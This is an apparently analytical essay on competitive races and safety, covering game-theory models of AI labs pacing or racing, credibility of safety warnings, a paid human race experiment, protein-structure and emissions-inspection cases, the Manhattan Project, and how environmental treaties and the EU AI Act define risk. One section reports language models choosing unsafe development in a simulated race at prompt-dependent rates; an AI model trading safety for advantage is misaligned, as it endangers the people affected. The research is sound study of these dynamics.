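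Faster safety work makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because a small gap brings only a small hazard.

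These results depend on the race having no end. In this model, a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business and can always speed up in response, which the loser of a winner-takes-all race to AGI could not do.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use stronger models internally than they have released. To model this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag *L* before a firm's progress becomes visible. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. The rival can then match its speed but cannot close the gap, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

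Pacing can continue despite a longer lag when the hazard is higher. Under the model's formulas, with the same values as above, pacing holds at a hazard of 0.06 only if progress stays hidden for about a year or less. At 0.10 the lag can be as long as 5.8 years, and above 0.15 pacing can hold at any lag. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so openness can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research. The paper also assumes that a hidden model endangers nobody until its release, which is doubtful for models that already do much of a company's research.

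In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have nothing to gain by going on alone. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and it leads to certain disaster. If they learn sooner, the race stops in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to stop second, so both may go somewhat too far.

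Trust matters as well as visibility. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops racing. When trust that the rival is not this type is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. Making monitoring even faster undoes this harm.

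This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a close race more dangerous. In their model, a team chooses only once, after learning how close its rivals are, so it can use that knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Once firms can respond to each other's moves, they can also use it to detect cheating. I think the second situation is closer to the AI industry, where companies release new models every few months and adjust to what their rivals release.

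### Warnings from a competitor

Unlike the firms in these models, real developers have to estimate how large the hazard is, and one that discovers a danger can warn the others. In the example above, a warning that raised both firms' estimate from 0.04 to 0.06 would make pacing possible, and one that raised it from 0.10 to 0.16 would rule out the race. But the others may doubt the warning, because it comes from a competitor that would gain if they slowed down.

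*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a case from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, treats suspicion between rivals as a cause of delay. In the model, two labs each have a private early-warning system and decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show their evidence to the other. If one lab shares evidence of danger but the other suspects it has been exaggerated, they do not act together.

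A lab that raises false alarms to make its rival pause also makes its true warnings less credible. Suppose there is a real danger in 20 cases out of 100 and the lab always warns of it, but it also raises a false alarm in half of the other 80. The rival then hears 20 true warnings and 40 false ones, so any given warning has only a one-in-three chance of being true. If the rival could check the evidence well enough to expose four in five false alarms, only 8 would get through, and 71 per cent of the remaining warnings would be true. This fits the ICML model's conclusion that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. Showing only the most alarming evidence makes warnings less credible, because it undermines trust in everything the labs share.

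The same model produces a "hysteresis trap," in which labs tolerate too much risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. A lab that starts a costly safety project alone falls behind, and it cannot count on its warning to persuade its rival to join. Each lab therefore waits for stronger evidence than it would need if both were sure to act, and even a compelling warning may leave both racing.

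A warning can also hurt the lab that sends it when the rival believes it. In Ding's model a warning comes with proof, so the rival does not doubt the danger. But the warning also suggests that the sender is advanced, since advanced projects turn up dangerous capabilities more often. In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up if it thinks the sender is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. Advanced labs lose three times as much as others when a rival speeds up in response, so only 18 per cent of them report their findings, compared with 28 per cent of the other labs. The rival still speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

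Paying labs to report does not solve this. Nearly doubling the reward raises the reporting rates to 33 and 50 per cent, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the warnings slightly raise the risk of an accident. A confidential channel to the people who can fix the danger works better. In the example, it cuts the rival's response to a public warning from 61 to 8 per cent, and the fall in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. An unpaid lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It therefore warns only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the rival's reaction, so unpaid warnings always reduce the risk in this model.

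There is little direct evidence that safety warnings speed up real labs. Ding notes that public records do not show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but it was reacting to news of a rival's progress, not to a warning about danger.

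An accident could be a more convincing warning than a competitor's report. Some researchers expect a limited disaster to affect AI as Chernobyl affected nuclear power. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such a "warning shot" would change little in a winner-takes-all race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. The accident could even speed up a developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies more reason for hope, because in that paper a higher hazard always favours pacing. The two papers reach different conclusions because they differ on whether a developer believes its own restraint can change what its rivals do.

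### People in a paid race

All these models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a simple race for money. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

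| Own choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The table gives a player's earnings per round, in units worth two pence. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. The winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

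Two players who always chose safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect about 61 each in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group.

To interpret the results, the experimenters built an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's predictions at its main setting. The last column below compares them with what people did from the second round on.

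| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People responded to the risk much less than the model's players did. The experimenters had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its members did play unsafe more often. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The evolutionary model fits the data only if earnings matter two hundred times less than at its main setting, which suggests that many players were not working out what paid best.

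The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into a 70 per cent chance. In a fuller analysis that let the effects depend on one another, the odds were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had played unsafe, for players who had last chosen safe and were about level with the rival.

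The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing unsafe, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for the player's first move. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

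The experimenters looked for both effects only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and they warn against treating either as causal. In the type of analysis they had originally planned, even the effect of the rival's last move falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.057). The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to take risks. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so an unsafe choice could not hurt a losing player unless it helped that player catch up. Some of what looks like fear of falling behind may therefore have been a sensible response to these rules.

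### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The rates for the seven models they compared ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was closest to the human rate.

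Players with similar averages still played differently. The researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of moves. People showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano kept to three cautious ones in 95 per cent of its games. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended mostly on the gap between the players.

The instructions affected the models' choices more than anything in the game did. Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff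 only 17 per cent. They did not run this test on the seven models in the comparison, which may well understand the game better. So far, the results are better evidence of how models respond to a prompt than of how competitors respond to a race.

Some games had three to five players, and the two models that played them showed no steady trend in safety as the number of players rose. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so this is not good evidence against the prediction that more competitors mean less safety.

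### From players to developers

The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because it had no comparison group who faced the same choices without a rival. It also followed the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which only the player who cuts corners suffers the setback. It therefore does not test whether rivals pace themselves when a disaster would hurt them both. Laboratory games about climate thresholds do involve a shared danger, because the whole group loses if its members do too little.

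Players also saw each other's moves, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. Real developers see much less, and the models above suggest that this makes restraint harder. But developers can also talk to each other, sign agreements and lobby for rules, and they have to consider their reputations and regulators. A company's decisions pass through boards, investors and safety teams, while each player in the experiment was one person spending about 20 minutes on a task to earn at most a few pounds.

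States that fall behind have options missing from the formal models, in which a competitor can only speed up, slow down or stop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and companies in an AI race. It reports that strong safety efforts in these games have often failed because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its adversary from locking in its lead. This finding is based on the impressions of the people who ran the games, without a controlled comparison.

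## What real races did to quality and safety

Researchers need an objective measure of care to test whether racing makes real competitors less careful, and few fields have one. Structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has such a measure, and its scientists often race to publish first.

### Races to publish a protein

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public repository where biologists deposit their results. To find a structure, a team grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays and fits a model to the data. Hill and Stein built a quality index from three standard scores, which measure how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the team set aside while building it, and how many of the model's bond angles are physically unlikely.

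They measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit, which leaves out the often slow work of growing the crystal. They counted two teams as racing if the second had already deposited its structure when the first team's became public. About 8 per cent of structures from ordinary university and company laboratories were in such a race.

A scientist who fears a rival may hurry even if no rival exists. Hill and Stein therefore also estimated each protein's "potential", the number of citations scientists would have expected from its known features before anyone solved its structure. The table compares proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

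| Measure | High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6 per cent |
| Time from X-rays to deposit | about 2.5 months shorter, from about 1.8 years |
| Quality index | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations moves a structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter, so the work on the most important proteins was the least careful.

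The quality gap might arise because important proteins are harder to solve, but allowing for a protein's size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, shrinks the gap by only about 10 per cent. A better test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary laboratories, so they have much less reason to fear coming second.

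The publicly funded groups spent nearly two months longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while ordinary laboratories spent about two and a half months less. Quality was lower for high-potential proteins in both, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the publicly funded groups and 0.7 in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 to competition, and consider this a cautious estimate because the publicly funded groups may also race a little.

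The direct comparison is much weaker. Structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein reply that an actual race is a poor measure of the threat a team perceived, because many teams that feared a rival had none. This is plausible, but it means their case depends on the comparison with the publicly funded groups and on a survey.

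In the survey, 309 structural biologists imagined a project of their own. Those told that they very likely had a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was very unlikely. A likely rival reduced planned quality checks by only 3.4 per cent overall, but by 5 to 10 per cent for the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers gave similar results in most of the other fields it covered. At most about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied to either survey, and people may not do what they say they would.

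Coming second in these races hurts a project but does not ruin it. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), Northwestern University's business school magazine, second-place projects are nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21 per cent fewer citations. Apparently, competitors can hurry even when a race is far from winner-takes-all.

Later teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A catastrophe, unlike a poor protein structure, might not leave time for a second attempt.

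### Inspectors who compete for customers

New York State relies on private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. A car owner usually wants a pass, but a false pass harms everyone who breathes the air. Because the state fixes the price of a test, garages can compete on leniency but not on price. They have a reason to be lenient, since owners whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to return the following year.

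*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It counted facilities within 0.2 miles of each other, or about two city blocks, as rivals. After controlling for neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage, it found that each extra rival was associated with a 0.09 percentage point increase in the pass rate. Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so a little over one in every hundred failing cars would pass instead. The first rival had about three times this effect.

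| Cars or facilities | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | about 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | no clear change |
| Facilities that test only their own fleets | no rise |

These differences suggest cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, which the rules made easier to do with cars built before 2001. Fleet facilities have no customers to lose, and owners of luxury cars are less likely to shop around. New garages, 40 per cent of which closed within a year, responded most strongly to rivals.

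Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, though they warn that they cannot prove cause and effect because garages choose where to open. Some garages risked giving such passes even though the state audited every facility at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

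Other private inspectors, including outside auditors of AI developers, could have the same problem as the garages. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its clients can easily replace it.

### Why the atomic bomb project outlasted its rival

Fear of a German atomic bomb started the American project. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. As Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did.

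The Germans understood the possibilities, but they thought a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. In mid-1942 they stopped treating the bomb as a priority, just as the United States moved from research to production. Each side had guessed wrong about the other's plans.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress. The British could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and saw no sign of the large factories a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not accept this conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. Speaking to members of Congress that June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson already described the race with Germany in the past tense.

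In November 1944 Alsos, an Allied mission that seized German laboratories and scientists, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The American project carried on, and nine months later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Groves had good reason to be cautious, because failing to find a German bomb project did not prove that none existed. But the uncertainty also suited him. Wellerstein observes that the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it could justify almost anything.

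The Manhattan Project had become too expensive to abandon. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes a War Department official who predicted that Congress would investigate the project only if it failed, and would then investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism".

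Officials also had other uses for the bomb. In May 1943 a committee that included Groves discussed dropping the first one on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani takes this as a sign that Japan was the expected target from early on, although he calls the evidence fragmentary. Wellerstein sees some signs that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany if one had been ready in early 1945. The Soviet Union was also a possible new rival. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

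Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944 because Germany was no longer a threat. Wellerstein says no other scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory did so. Colleagues who had also joined because of Germany most often stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan or worried about their careers. Security officials forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons with anyone, so his example could not persuade others to leave.

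In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rival is far behind can be completely safe and still win. The United States was in roughly this position by late 1944 and did not slow down. This is not a clean test of the model, which leaves out the war with Japan, a separate reason to hurry. Even so, the United States started the race on a suspicion and continued it despite strong evidence that its rival had dropped out.

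The project also helped to create a real rival. Soviet spies stole its secrets, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The online essay *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the American effort brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, but nobody can know what would have happened without it.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) says scientists were right to push for the Manhattan Project in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. Better intelligence could have reduced the need for it. The article also warns that AI may be especially prone to imagined races, because software is hard to verify and a country can fake progress fairly easily.

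Before its mistake about Soviet missiles, the United States had already raced against an imagined Soviet lead in bombers. In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. *Are you really in a race?* reports that the Soviet Union had only 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956. Soviet leaders made a similar mistake when they expanded their secret biological weapons programme partly because they assumed the United States was cheating too.

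The essay includes these cases because the fears were wrong, so they do not show how often such fears are wrong. It also gives an example of the opposite error. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

### Where standards held or rose

Competition can also improve quality when customers can see what they are getting. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and car dealers that faced more competition kept more goods in stock, though studies of some other businesses found the reverse.

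Governments can also compete by weakening their rules to attract business from one another, in a regulatory "race to the bottom". In *Regulatory Federalism and Environmental Protection in the United States* (2000), John List and Shelby Gerking looked at the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave American states more control over environmental policy. They found no sign of such a race.

David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) examined how states enforced federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax enforcement when its economic competitors were more lenient, but would not tighten it when they were stricter. Konisky found that states responded to their competitors, but without this bias toward leniency.

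One likely reason is that pollution control is a small part of most companies' costs, so few would move to avoid it. Companies also consider wages, transport and customers when choosing a location. This is less reassuring for AI, whose developers can relocate fairly easily.

The evidence on working conditions is less encouraging. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati, in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (2013), found that countries tend to lower their labour standards when others do. The effect was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. Comparing written rules can therefore miss a race to the bottom, as it would have in New York, where emissions limits stayed the same while some garages stopped applying them.

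Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel describes how California's limits on car exhaust influenced the rest of the United States. California's market was too large for carmakers to ignore, so they learned to build cleaner cars. In 1990 Congress raised national standards to California's level. German carmakers that already met American limits had less to fear from strict rules in Europe, and could gain an advantage over rivals that did not. Vogel called this the "California effect" and contrasted it with the "Delaware effect", in which states compete for business by offering looser rules.

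### What separates the two patterns

The most important difference is whether a company can escape a rule by moving. California's emissions limits apply to every car sold there, wherever the factory is, so a carmaker can't avoid them by relocating. A rule about how factories operate covers only those in the government's territory. Market size also matters, because companies may stop selling in a small market with expensive rules.

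Enforcement also requires someone who can tell whether a company is complying and has a reason to care. California's regulators could test a car's exhaust themselves. New York relied on garages to test cars, and the garages' customers wanted to pass. A journal's reviewers cannot easily tell that a biologist stopped improving a crystal two months early.

How much a competitor loses by being slower than a rival also matters. A carmaker that met California's limits did not fall behind, because every competitor in that market had to meet them too, but a biologist who takes extra care can lose credit for a discovery. Hill and Stein add that haste lowers quality only where quality comes from steady work, since extra time may not help much where quality depends on a sudden breakthrough.

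AI could follow either pattern, depending on which activity a government regulates. The government of a large market could require safety tests for every AI model sold there, and foreign developers would have to comply or give up those customers. A developer's own safety policy cannot force a rival to do the same. But a sales rule would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, or one that a government builds for its military. In those cases the race resembles the atomic bomb project more than the car market, because the competitor is not selling the model and so does not need anyone's permission to sell it.

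## How environmental agreements define a risk by its nature

Before governments can regulate a dangerous activity, they have to agree on what the danger is. The ozone treaty defines the danger by a list of chemicals, the treaty on long-lasting pollutants by a set of tests for chemicals, and the climate treaty by an outcome to avoid. Each definition affects what the treaty can require of a country and which dangers it does not cover.

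### The ozone treaty's weighted list

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were becoming standard in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Halons, used in some fire extinguishers, do similar damage by releasing bromine.

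The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) controls only the chemicals in its annexes. Each ozone-depleting chemical on the list has an ozone-depletion potential, which is the amount of ozone a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. The UN Environment Programme's copy of *Annex A*, the original list of five CFCs and three halons, gives CFC-113 a value of 0.8 and halon-1301 a value of 10. A country multiplies its production of each chemical by this value and adds up the results to get a total for each group.

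| Chemical | Group | Tonnes produced | Ozone-depletion potential | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | CFCs | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| CFC-113 | CFCs | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Halon-1301 | halons | 100 | 10.0 | 1,000 |

This country's total for CFCs is 1,400 weighted tonnes. If it has to halve that, it can make 700 fewer tonnes of CFC-11, or it can stop making CFC-113 and make 300 fewer tonnes of CFC-11. Because of the weighting, it can start with whichever CFC is cheapest to replace. Cuts in halons would not count toward the CFC reduction, because halons have their own limit.

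The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Governments can therefore work from factory and customs records instead of measuring how much gas leaks from millions of refrigerators.

### How the list changes

Three expert panels advise the treaty's members, one on atmospheric science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. After reviewing the evidence, the members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical or correct its ozone-depletion potential. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. These changes, called adjustments, normally take effect after six months and bind every member, including those that voted against them.

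The Montreal Protocol's 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the limit on HCFCs, a milder group of chemicals that was replacing CFCs. A developed country's limit had been its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption. The adjustments cut the 3.1 per cent to 2.8 per cent, so a country that had consumed 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989 lost 300 tonnes of its allowance.

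Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members have agreed on five amendments, and the latest dealt with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a problem the treaty had helped to create. HFCs replaced HCFCs in air conditioners because they do little harm to ozone. They are also powerful greenhouse gases, and IISD reports that the treaty's members did not take this into account.

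The climate treaty's 1997 Kyoto Protocol already aimed to limit HFCs, while the ozone treaty was encouraging their use. When some countries proposed controlling HFC production under the ozone treaty, officials from the climate treaty objected that the gases were their responsibility. The ozone treaty's members added HFCs anyway in 2016 and weighted each gas by its effect on warming.

Weighting chemicals by warming instead of ozone depletion changes which ones rank as most harmful. According to the Montreal Protocol's annexes, CFC-115 has the lowest ozone-depletion potential of the original five CFCs, at 0.6, but its 100-year global warming potential is 7,370, higher than CFC-11's 4,750.

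### Tests for chemicals not yet on a list

The 2001 Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, such as the pesticide DDT. It also works through lists, but it has published tests for adding chemicals to them. Any member can propose a chemical, and *Annex D* sets out the evidence the member must provide.

| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | half-life over 2 months in water, or over 6 months in soil or sediment | signs that the chemical is persistent enough for other reasons |
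| Bioaccumulation | over 5,000 times as concentrated in aquatic species as in water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | high build-up in other species, high toxicity, or measurements in living things |
| Long-range transport | half-life in air over 2 days, if the chemical travels mainly by air | worrying levels far from the source, monitoring data, or models |
| Harm | none | evidence of harm, or toxicity data that point to possible damage |

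If a chemical has a half-life of exactly two months, 1/64 of it remains after a year. Log Kow compares how readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, which stands in for body fat, with how readily it dissolves in water. A value of 5 means that it dissolves 100,000 times as readily in octanol.

A committee of 31 experts checks each proposal against these criteria. It then prepares a risk profile, which considers whether the chemical is likely to do significant harm far from its source, and looks at the options for controlling it. The treaty's members decide whether to list it. The transport test identifies chemicals that need a treaty, since a country can deal on its own with a pesticide that stays in its fields.

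Tests can catch chemicals that nobody was worried about when governments signed the treaty, but they reflect the concerns of their time. Bioaccumulation became a criterion because scientists in the 1990s were worried about top predators. Some environmental chemists object that the criterion could exclude chemicals that reach remote places at harmful levels without building up in animals. The treaty partly addresses this objection by accepting evidence of high toxicity in place of the bioaccumulation figure.

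### An outcome without a number

The 1992 UN climate convention defines the risk by the outcome countries want to avoid. Article 2 sets the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but does not specify that level. It adds that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should be able to continue.

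Scientists can estimate what a given amount of warming would do to harvests or coral reefs, but calling that warming dangerous is also a judgement about which losses are acceptable. European environment ministers chose a limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures in 1996, and members of the UN climate convention adopted it in 2010. Small island states, some of which could disappear under rising seas, pressed for 1.5 °C. Members of the 2015 Paris Agreement aim to keep warming well below 2 °C and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C.

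The Paris Agreement's temperature limits do not specify how much any one country must cut its emissions. Average warming from 2023 to 2025 was above 1.5 °C. These limits refer to longer averages, but even a permanent breach would not put any particular country in violation. By contrast, a country that makes CFCs for ordinary uses after its deadline has clearly broken the Montreal Protocol.

The climate treaty has achieved less than the ozone treaty, but the missing number cannot be the main reason. The Kyoto Protocol listed six greenhouse gases or groups of gases, weighted them by their warming effect and set binding limits for developed countries, much as the ozone treaty had done. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about 75 per cent between 1990 and 2024. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, whereas CFCs were a small part of the economy and had replacements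 within reach. A weighted list makes it easy to see which countries are limiting their emissions, but it does not reduce the cost of doing so.

### Matching the definition to the danger

The three dangers differ in where they strike, how fast they develop, how many sources they have, and whether anyone can undo them.

| Danger | Where it strikes | Can it be undone? | Pace | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
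| Ozone loss | worldwide, worst over Antarctica | yes, over decades | mostly gradual, with a sudden Antarctic hole | a small number of chemical producers |
| Persistent pollutants | often far from the source | slowly, as the chemicals break down | gradual | factories, farms and incinerators |
| Climate change | worldwide, but unevenly | only in part | gradual, with possible abrupt shifts | almost every industry and household |

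A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage to the ozone layer wherever a country releases it, so one set of weights for comparing chemicals works for the whole world. Few companies produced CFCs, which made it practical to regulate production. Climate change has far too many sources for governments to deal with only a handful of companies, although they could still regulate fuel where it is extracted.

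If harm is irreversible, regulating only after it appears is too late. The Stockholm Convention deals with this by accepting toxicity data that indicate possible damage. Waiting is also risky when harm is abrupt. In 1985 three British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that no atmospheric model had predicted. That loss is reversible, and IISD expects the ozone layer there to recover later this century.

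AI can cause very different kinds of harm. Voice-cloning fraud hurts particular victims, and a bank can sometimes return the money. An engineered virus could spread worldwide within weeks. Few developers can train the most advanced models. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and nobody can recall every copy. A single definition of AI risk would have to cover all of these cases.

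### A framework in 1985, controls in 1987

Governments adopted a plan for research and monitoring of the ozone layer in 1977, and in 1981 they decided to draft a treaty. The resulting 1985 Vienna Convention committed its members to research, monitoring and cooperation. It contained no controls on CFCs, but it included a procedure for adding binding agreements later.

One obstacle to an agreement on CFCs in 1985 was a disagreement over what to control. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, which would have demanded little of its own industry at first. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited each country's total production and consumption, measured in tonnes weighted by how much ozone each chemical can destroy. Each country could choose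 which uses to give up, so negotiators no longer had to agree on spray cans.

The framework gave governments a place to continue negotiating, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole added urgency. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. Climate negotiators later followed the same order, with a framework in 1992 and binding limits in 1997, but had much less success. Starting with a framework can help countries that agree on the problem but not on the remedy, though it does not guarantee strong controls.

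### What counts as an AI risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, puts special duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* summarises the definition as covering risks with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. Like "dangerous interference" in the climate convention, this definition describes bad outcomes without specifying how bad they must be.

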